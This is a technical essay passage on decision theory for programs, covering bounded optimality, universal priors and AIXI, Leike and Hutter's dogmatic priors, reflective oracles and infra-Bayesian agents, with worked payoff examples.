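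A better reason to choose A is that other predictors might reward the opposite choice. Suppose that in Scenario 3 the left envelope holds the million if the simulated player chose A, and that this scenario has probability r. The B program is then better only if q is greater than 0.001 + 0.998r. If Scenarios 2 and 3 are equally likely, their effects roughly cancel, and the A program is better. The same reasoning applies to the wilder traps in the thread, such as a predictor who pays a billion dollars to anyone who recited a particular list of prime numbers during Scenario 1, because a predictor who pays only those who stayed silent seems at least as likely.

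Some of these pairs don't cancel, though. For example, someone who would keep a promise when nobody is watching is more likely to meet people who reward this than people who punish it. The claim that the pairs cancel therefore also rests on an assumption about p, which may be false.

### Where the distribution comes from

The obvious reply is to "just use priors". The commenter who mentioned it wasn't fully satisfied and wanted a decision theory that needs only the "local" description of each problem. Such a theory would presumably choose A in Scenario 1 and lose in Scenario 2.

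In Russell and Subramanian's environments, one program can often be best whatever the probabilities are. If environments respond only to actions, and the program always knows which problem it faces, its choice in one problem has no effect on its payoff in another. The best program then makes the best choice in each problem, as long as the machine has room for it. In Scenario 2, however, the program's payoff depends on what it would do in Scenario 1. The right choice in Scenario 1 therefore depends on q, which is not in the description of Scenario 1, so a theory that uses only that description cannot be sure of picking the best program.

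Others in the thread disagreed about what q is. One wanted the decision theory that does best under the "true distribution" of what will happen. Someone replied that no true distribution exists, because probabilities depend on what a person knows. The first commenter insisted that one does exist, even if nobody knows it, and was willing to accept approximations.

Both sides can agree to use the measured frequency if the same program will face these problems thousands of times, but there is no frequency to measure if it will face only one of them, once. A programmer who thinks q is 1/500 will then install the B program, and one who thinks q is 1/5,000 will install the A program. Both have applied the definition correctly, and the definition doesn't determine which of them is right about q.

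Even good measurements can mislead when the environment reads the program. Another commenter illustrated this with the game of paper, stone, scissors. A scientist watches the opponent and reports that in 100 games they will play paper 35 times, stone 32 times and scissors 33 times. Always playing scissors should therefore win 35 games and lose 32. This works until the opponent finds out and starts playing stone. The mistake was to base p on the opponent's past moves instead of on how the opponent responds to a known strategy. Against such an opponent, the best program chooses each of the three moves with equal probability, using random numbers the opponent can't see.

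Bell and colleagues give a more practical example. A manufacturer wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully or aggressively, so it has each car pick a style at random every morning. Other drivers can't tell which style a car is using that day, so they behave the same towards both, and the careful days probably look better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of its cars. The manufacturer needed to know the value of a program that always drives carefully, but the experiment only measured the value of driving carefully for a day.

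Software that learns by trial and error can make the same mistake. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, let x be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 10x on average, while taking both pays 5 + 10x. Taking both pays 5 more at any x, so an agent that learns the value of each action moves towards taking both. But the policy's average payoff is x × 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always take one box (x = 1), which earns 10. A learner that settles on taking both earns 5.

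Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every action that policy takes must be the best one given the policy. In this problem, only taking both boxes meets that condition. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. A standard learning method can therefore fail to find the best program even when that program is simple.

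For some kinds of uncertainty, a faster machine can make up for not knowing p. Russell and Subramanian build a program for unknown deadlines. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If a signal announces the deadline, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the best program for any distribution of deadlines on the original machine. No increase in speed does the same for Scenarios 1 and 2, because a program can't choose both A and B in Scenario 1. Someone who doesn't know q has to take it from a more general prior, or use a standard such as the worst case or regret.

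### The programmer and the running program

Russell and Subramanian apply their standard to programs because programs are what designers control. This leaves open whether each thing the best program does is rational. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose to one who also follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. So one can judge programs by their average payoff and still judge each act by what it will bring about.

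Richard Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* for judging a disposition separately from the actions it produces, using a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe does so, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Everyone can see this too, so Tom leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and both die. Chappell thinks that taking the pill was wise but that ignoring the last threat was still a disastrous choice.

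A program can't keep the benefit of the pill and avoid the explosion. If it ignores threats until someone really makes one and then gives in, a Tom who could read its code would see that it gives in, and would threaten it. A designer can only compare whole programs, and as with the blackmailer who sometimes misjudges a victim, refusing may be best if such glitches are rare enough. This doesn't refute Chappell, who agrees that the disposition was worth having.

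The best program also needn't have its designer's goals. Russell and Subramanian define the payoff as the designer's, and the program need not contain any representation of it. Schwarz uses this point to defend causal decision theory. An engineer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could build one that follows causal decision theory and has enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying. Refusing to pay is then rational given the agent's own preferences, even when paying would have earned its designer more.

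In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a program and its programmer have the same goal but seem to need different advice. The programmer submits the program, and a predictor independently picks another program, X, at random. The two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and the programmer collects the payoff, which is 3 if only X cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only the programmer's program does. Before they play, the programmer's program is told truthfully whether X has the same code. X is always told that the code is the same, whether or not it is.

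Program D never cooperates, and program C cooperates only if it receives "yes". If X is C, it receives "yes" and cooperates, so a programmer who sent D gets 3, while one who sent C gets 2. Against any other X, C and D both betray and earn the same. D is therefore the better program to send, and no program does better than D against any X.

Suppose the programmer instead sent a general-purpose reasoner that tries to maximise the programmer's payoff, and it hears "yes". If code like its own cooperates here, both players cooperate and the payoff is 2; otherwise it is 1. According to the post, causal reasoning also favours cooperating, because a program that hears "yes" is far more likely to be X than to be the programmer's player. Functional decision theory gives the same answer. The updateless answer is to betray, because the best program in its place would do so. Under all of these approaches,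 the programmer should have sent D.

The two calculations disagree because the programmer compares C and D against the same X, while the program that has heard "yes" compares a case in which X is C with one in which X is D. It is better for the programmer if X is C. One commenter said that the only question is whether to use the probabilities from before or after hearing "yes", that no deeper fact settles this, and that using the later ones feels more natural. Another thought the updateless answer was right and saw nothing strange about it.

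Because p is in place before the program runs, bounded optimality uses the earlier probabilities and selects D. Anyone who thinks cooperating was the rational act can accept this, but must then also accept that a program which acts rationally at every step may not be the best one to install.

Orseau and Ring write that only the people who wrote the agent's initial program exercise genuine choice, because the environment computes everything the agent does. But they add that programmers are part of the environment too, so by the same reasoning the environment produces the programmers' choices as much as the program's.

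*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "a better decision theory" could mean. Under one, we suppose that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. Taking both boxes is then better in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle can make the prediction wrong. Under another, we ask which programmers build the agents that do best, and the answer may be different. The post argues that nothing remains to debate once we say exactly which question we are asking. Russell and Subramanian's definition is that exact, but two programmers who accept it, have the same machine and want the same payoff can still install different programs because they started from different distributions of environments.

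## A universal prior over all computable environments

The two programmers would have nothing to disagree about if everybody ought to start from the same prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate in 1964, in which a predictor considers every program that might be generating its data and gives shorter programs more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined this prior with the goal of maximizing reward and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) expresses the hope that AIXI would be a "parameterless" model of an optimal rational agent, leaving nothing for a designer to choose.

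### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all the computable ones, which are roughly those that a program could simulate. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest description of environment E on some chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. The prior weight of E is then

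w(E) = 2^(−K(E))

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. As evidence comes in, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted it well. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all environments by weight. Later rewards usually count for less, which keeps the total finite. AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring in more reward than it gives up by exploring.

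Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, scores any policy in the same way. If V(π, E) is the expected reward of policy π in environment E, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ w(E) × V(π, E)

This is Russell and Subramanian's average with the universal prior in place of the designer's own distribution. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that other agents can earn more than AIXI in some environments, but that none earns more on average under this prior.

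No program can match AIXI's score over an unlimited future, because AIXI isn't computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a definition than an algorithm. But a program's score can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's. A program can store AIXI's first k actions for every possible history in a table, and if k is large enough, later rewards hardly affect the score. So for every program there is another with a higher score, as there was against the opponent who stops paying. Again, a limit on program length ensures that a best one exists.

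All of this still depends on a choice, because the length of a description depends on the universal machine that reads it.

### What another machine costs a predictor

Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it has an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, changing machines makes each description at most 1,000 bits longer.

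The choice of machine matters little for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of zeros and ones that some program generates, the number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the sequence's shortest description. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because the method isn't a program. Changing the machine therefore adds only a limited number of possible errors, which hardly matter over a billion digits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

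The guarantee is weaker for short sequences. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor choice of machine can make the limit on errors arbitrarily large, though always finite. For example, a limit of 1,000 errors is useless to someone who has only 500 digits to predict.

Leike and Hutter (2015) looked for a similar guarantee for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and described their results as "entirely negative". Unlike a predictor, which sees the correct digit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, so it can hold a false belief about some other action forever.

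### A prior under which every policy is optimal

Leike and Hutter's first example is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and cares only about the first m steps. They construct a universal machine on which every program begins with m extra bits. The first of these bits determines whether the machine swaps the buttons at step 1, the second does the same for step 2, and so on.

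If m is 1, each environment now comes in two versions with equal weight, one of which has the buttons swapped. Pressing 1 in one version earns the same reward as pressing 0 in the other, so both buttons have the same expected reward. When m is larger, every step has its own bit, so learning that the buttons were swapped at one step doesn't help at the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

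Like the usual prior, this one gives positive weight to every computable environment. The machine is easy to call unnatural, as Leike and Hutter do, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and would need rebuilding for an agent with a longer lifetime.

### A prior that makes AIXI copy any program

The dogmatic prior has neither of those defects. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button". They then add extra weight to a punishing environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. For some small number ε, the punishing environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, and the ordinary prior gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

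With ε = 0.1, these shares are 10/11, or about 0.909, and 1/11, or about 0.091. Suppose AIXI considers disobeying π. It would get nothing in the punishing environment, and at most 1 if the ordinary prior is right. Disobeying is therefore worth at most

0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 ≈ 0.091

The punishing environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, so following π has the same expected value under both parts of the prior. AIXI therefore does what π would do as long as that value is above 0.1.

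Experience can't correct this. While AIXI follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. After a million steps, the expected value of deviating is still at most 0.091. AIXI can deviate only if the expected value of following π falls to 0.1 or below.

Leike and Hutter describe a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted digit, with a policy π that gets every third digit right. AIXI copies π and averages 1/3, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. AIXI would do well in this game if it maximized only the reward for the next digit. Once it had learned the sequence, it would expect almost no reward from copying a wrong guess by π, and it would ignore any later consequences of departing from π.

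The same change of prior would do a predictor almost no harm. The new prior gives any sequence of digits at least 1/11 of the probability that the ordinary prior gave it. If each halving of the probability of what happened counts as one bit of loss, the predictor loses at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, over an unlimited sequence. AIXI, by contrast, can lose most of the reward it might have earned in its lifetime. It still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, so it is wrong only about the things it never tries.

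### Scores without a fixed meaning

If AIXI can copy any computable policy, it can copy a terrible one. Leike and Hutter infer that an AIXI built on one machine can have a Legg–Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on another machine.

One can also keep AIXI and change the machine that sets the score. If AIXI's first action is to press the left button, the new machine can put 99% of the weight on an environment where any agent that presses left first gets a reward of 0 forever and every other agent gets 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with another button scores at least 0.99. The environment is fair, because its rewards depend only on what the agent does and it contains no copy of AIXI. Conversely, any program can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter mention a program that does nothing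 as an example.

Pareto optimality doesn't require a prior, but it can't help a critic of priors choose between policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had already proved this for AIXI.

Suppose some rival policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then after some history h, the two policies would take different actions. Consider an environment that first reproduces the observations and rewards in h. If the agent then does what π would do, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π isn't.

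When the only environments were two versions of Newcomb's problem, Pareto optimality at least excluded a program that crashed in both. It excludes no program once all computable environments are considered, because for any behaviour there is an environment that rewards it.

### Is there a natural machine?

A more natural universal machine than the dogmatic one might give the right prior, but *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists the identification of natural machines as an open problem. Markus Müller tried to solve it in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another. He considered moving at random from machine to machine, favouring those with short interpreters, and weighting each machine by how often it is visited in the long run. The attempt failed because no stable set of weights exists.

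Another idea is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. The restriction also fails to exclude simple dogmas. By their figures, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs only 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. An interpreter in the other direction must include a description of the policy π, but this is short for a policy like "always press the left button".

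We could also average the priors of all the universal machines. Young studies such averages as a model of learning from a collection of data, and proves that the possible averages are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so every average is equivalent to the prior of some single machine. We would still have to choose how much weight to give each machine, instead of choosing one machine.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is sensible advice for prediction, but it helps less against a dogmatic prior, because data showing other agents pressing the right button safely would not rule out an environment that punishes only this agent for it.

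Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores much more than AIXI. Whichever universal machine defines its prior, its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero in the long run, which isn't true of AIXI. However, the shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent that is permanently trapped has no shortfall if nothing could do better from there. BayesExp must also take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. These problems matter less where every mistake can be repaired, and in one class of such environments an agent that simply follows its prior also learns to act optimally. A programmer who can't assume that mistakes are repairable has to rely on a prior to judge which experiments are too dangerous to try.

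### An agent outside its world

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, AIXI would leave out most of the problems predictors cause. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running them. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so no environment it considers can contain another AIXI or run a copy of AIXI to predict what it will do.

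The environments that AIXI considers include Newcomb's problem for an ordinary program, but none of them contains an exact predictor of AIXI itself. AIXI's guarantees cover only the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about.

Game theorists already knew this difficulty as the *grain of truth* problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. If each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents use strategies from that class.

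Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until the opponent betrays, whichever comes first, and then betrays forever. A player who expects the opponent to start betraying at round 20 does best to start at round 19, and that strategy is also in the class. But the example covers only one game and a very narrow set of opponents. Several later results for large classes were impossibility proofs.

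### An oracle that may toss a coin

Reflective oracles, which let players who read each other's code settle on fair coin tosses, also solve this problem. A machine can ask such an oracle whether some machine, which may itself consult the oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random. This machine tries to prove the oracle wrong:

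```
def M():
    if oracle("M returns 1 with probability > 1/2"):
        return 0
    return 1
```

If the oracle always answered "yes", M would always return 0, and if it always answered "no", M would always return 1, so the answer would be false either way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

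This also removes the trap in a two-box version of drnickbone's ten-box problem. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle about which box the target is more likely to take, and puts the money in the other box. The target queries the oracle about which box is more likely to hold the money, and takes that box. If the target were more likely to go left, the money would always be on the right, so the target would always go right, a contradiction. The same holds with left and right swapped. The target must therefore take each box with probability ½. This requires the oracle to favour neither box as the location of the money, so the money is equally likely to be in either box and no rival can win more than half the time.

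In the original problem, a rival won because the predictor could recognise an exact tie and apply a fixed rule. Here the shared oracle gives the predictor only a random answer at a tie. A predictor with a stronger source of information could still recognise the tie, so the target is safe only from predictors with nothing stronger than the shared oracle.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses these oracles to build a class of environments that can contain agents as powerful as the one doing the reasoning. An agent with the oracle can carry out the best policy under a prior over this class, so the class includes environments in which other agents follow such policies. This works for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, so it removes the gap between the agent and its world without favouring any of these priors. The dogmatic construction also applies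 here, since Leike and Hutter say that any Bayesian agent of this general kind is vulnerable if one may reweight its prior freely.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Its class of strategies contains every computable strategy and best replies under every reasonable prior over the class. The paper also proves that suitable strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, although there may be no way to tell how close any guess is.

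Some of the players use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. In any computable game, even one whose rules the players don't know, the probability that each of these players is playing a nearly best reply tends to 1.

This comes closer than the other results to removing the influence of the prior, because random exploration eventually overcomes a dogma. But as with BayesExp, a nearly best reply is only nearly best from the player's present position, which may be a pit. The theorem also doesn't determine which of several stable outcomes the players reach. Nearly every division of the $10 was stable in the bargaining game, so who gets the $9 may still depend on the players' priors.

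### Agents that predict themselves

One could try to avoid the oracle by letting AIXI's prior cover its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and test its prior on a very simple environment, where the reward equals the action (0 or 1). They prove that for some sequences of actions, the prior's probability for the correct series of rewards shrinks towards zero. Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes this problem in every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter proved the failure for the worst possible actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them.

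In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further and treat the agent and its surroundings as a single program, with a prior over such programs. The agent predicts its own next action along with everything else. It then chooses by evidential decision theory, and so cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universes these agents consider include some that contain such agents. One proof uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own universal prior. The new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's method, but all the agents that use it must have the same prior.

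Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of universal machine, but one of their theorems holds for every machine. If an agent and its environment both use the same complicated piece of code, a joint description of them needs to include that code only once. A universal prior therefore gives some such universes far more weight than it would if it treated the agent and the environment as independent. So whichever machine one picks, an agent of this kind will sometimes have reason to treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do, though the strength of that evidence depends on the machine.

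For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, Meulemans and colleagues find a machine and a computable environment with which the agent never settles on the policy that is best under its own beliefs. Dogmatic beliefs may also be harder to escape for an agent that reasons evidentially than for ordinary AIXI. Ordinary AIXI with such beliefs follows a prescribed policy because it expects the environment to punish deviation. An evidential agent may also follow the policy because deviating would be a sign that it already lives in a universe with low rewards. For any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make it a best response because deviating would be such a sign.

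With either oracle, the agents can predict one another only because they all consult the same one, and its answers are consistent from the start. Two programs written by different people have no such oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how well agents would do without it.

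## Standards of rationality without a single prior

A universal prior replaces the choice of a distribution with the choice of a machine. Other standards are meant to avoid both choices by evaluating a program without assuming how probable each environment is. Of the two best known, one uses the program's worst result and the other uses its largest missed gain. They can rank programs differently even in a very small problem.

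### The worst case and the largest regret

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $2,000 or nothing. A program may take one of them. The amounts come from Skalse's box problem, but here the contents don't depend on anyone's theory or code, and nobody knows how likely the opaque box is to hold the $2,000.

Under the worst-case standard, the best program is the one whose lowest average payoff, over all the environments under consideration, is highest. A program that takes the opaque box with probability p averages $1,000 × (1 − p) if that box is empty and $1,000 × (1 + p) if it is full. Its lowest average is therefore $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 0, so the program should always take the transparent box.

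Regret is the difference between the best payoff available in an environment and the payoff the program gets there. If the opaque box is full, the best payoff is $2,000 and the regret is $1,000 × (1 − p). If it is empty, the best payoff is $1,000 and the regret is $1,000 × p. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at p = ½, so a program that minimises its largest regret tosses a coin.

| Program | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
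|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the opaque box | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Toss a coin | $500 | $1,500 | $500 | $500 |

Neither calculation needs a probability for the $2,000, but the programmer has to pick one of the two standards and list the possible environments. Suppose someone points out that the opaque box might hold $10,000. The regret in that environment is $9,000 × (1 − p), and the largest regret is now smallest at p = 9/10, however far-fetched the new possibility is.

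The worst-case standard is unaffected by that possibility, but it is just as sensitive to bad ones. If both boxes might be empty, every program has a worst case of $0, so the standard can't rank them. The class of all computable environments includes one that never pays any program, so the worst-case standard is as uninformative there as Pareto optimality was. Getting a ranking requires excluding some environments, which has much the same effect as giving them zero probability.

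### Sets of distributions in place of single ones

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, assumes the worst case only for the parts of the world that an agent has no basis for predicting. Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP that the theory is for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Kosoy argues that an environment must be this complicated if it contains a predictor of the agent, because an agent that could predict the predictor's output could then do the opposite.

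An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, every second bit in an endless string might be 0, while no program could generate the rest. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities they assign to the others. An agent can learn this regularity and benefit from it without trying to predict the other bits.

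To evaluate a policy, the agent finds its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in each hypothesis h. It then averages these figures, giving each hypothesis a weight w(h):

value of a policy = Σ w(h) × (lowest expected payoff under h)

Infra-Bayesianism still uses a prior, since it gives weights to hypotheses, but the hypotheses are partial descriptions of the world instead of exact ones. In the problem with two boxes, suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of the $2,000 between 60% and 90%, and another allows any chance at all. In the worst case, the opaque box is worth 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second. The agent takes it only if the first hypothesis has a weight above 5/6.

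### An infinite reward for proving the predictor wrong

An agent that uses simple worst-case reasoning takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the forecast could be anything, taking one box might bring $0, while taking both brings at least $1,000. Kosoy gets the agent to take one box by adding an imaginary reward to its hypothesis. The predictor can still make any forecast, but the agent receives an infinite payoff if its choice ever proves the forecast wrong.

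| Choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. Its observations never contradict the hypothesis, because the predictor is never wrong and so the agent never receives the infinite payoff. Kosoy at first considered the infinite payoff an ad hoc device. In a later version, a wrong forecast leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

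The table covers only definite choices. An agent that tossed a coin would make either forecast wrong half the time, so its expected payoff would be infinite in both columns. The theory therefore has to exclude such policies or let the forecast depend on how the coin lands.

The coin-toss problem also requires a new rule for learning from evidence. In this problem, a predictor asks for $100 on heads, and on tails pays $10,000 to agents who would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has the better worst case, but an agent that sees heads and simply discards the tails branch refuses to pay. An agent using the infra-Bayesian rule keeps a record of what the discarded branch was worth. Under the forecast "will pay", that is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying is still worth $5,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the agent pays as it originally planned.

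This method fails in a variant where the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. If it wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never faces a full box, so its choice can't show that the prediction was wrong, and the infinite payoff never applies. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent would have done with a full one.

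Kosoy's theory therefore has its own fairness condition, that payoffs may not depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero. If the predictor sometimes fills the box at random, however rarely, the problem meets the condition and the agent leaves the $1,000. Adding noise to the agent's actions has a similar effect, though Kosoy finds this solution a little hacky. Kosoy says that when a problem that meets the condition is repeated, the agent's payoff approaches that of the best updateless policy, as long as the agent's prior includes the relevant hypothesis.

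### Learning what the worst case is

More recent work keeps the list of hypotheses but removes the prior over them. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only what the chosen arm produces. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and in every round an adversary picks one distribution from the chosen arm's set.

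An agent's regret in this setting is how far its average reward falls below the best average guaranteed by the true hypothesis. The agent can't be sure of matching the best arm, because the adversary may treat the arms differently from round to round. Suppose the true hypothesis allows one arm an average reward between 0.3 and 0.7 and another between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm guarantees 0.4, so an agent that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first arm would have given 0.7 all along.

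*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner for a class of such problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Whichever hypothesis is true, the learner's total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no program can solve them in polynomial time unless P = NP.

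A simpler version of the learner shows how this works without a prior. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and deliberately starts with a region that is too small. In each block of rounds, it plays the arm with the best worst case within the region. If the block's average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include that average. Starting with a small region makes the learner optimistic, so it tries arms that may turn out badly. The guarantee still holds only if the learner starts with the class of hypotheses and one of them is true, although a hypothesis now only has to describe part of the world.

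### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) reports experiments with the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. In a check on four bandit problems, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it was given a single distribution instead of a set.

The next problem has two arms that each pay 1 or nothing. The first arm's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism can change both chances every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible chances, and some priors favour the first arm.

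The worst possible regret is 0.3 per round for the second arm and 0.5 for the first, so the infra-Bayesian agent, which pulls the second, has a lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian whose prior leads it to pull the first. But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one extreme case, and the experimenters note that a uniform prior also favours the second arm. A program that pulls the second arm with probability 5/8, using random numbers the mechanism can't see, does better than the infra-Bayesian agent, with a worst-case expected regret of 0.1875 per round.

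The Newcomb experiment put $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the opaque box averages 10α dollars and taking both boxes averages 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent correctly switched at that point. But the experimenters had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that the code computes the best policy from a correct model, which the updateless calculation also does.

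In the last and most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that gave the reward more often also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave the reward more often, but used the worst case for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

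| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trap had a 1% chance of catastrophe. If that was the setup, the typical infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap once in a risky world, but pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a safe one. Its caution makes it do far better than an agent with a badly wrong prior, but considerably worse than an agent with a right one. Anyone choosing which agent to install therefore has to judge how common risky worlds are and how far to trust that judgement.

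### What trial and error converges to

An agent might avoid priors by trying each action, keeping a running estimate of the reward it brings, and favouring the actions that have brought the most. Bell and colleagues proved that when the environment responds to the policy, such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are best given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner in the long run chooses only actions with the highest estimates, and that if its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

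The proof is short. If the final policy kept taking an action that was worse than another, accurate estimates would eventually show this, and the learner would stop taking it.

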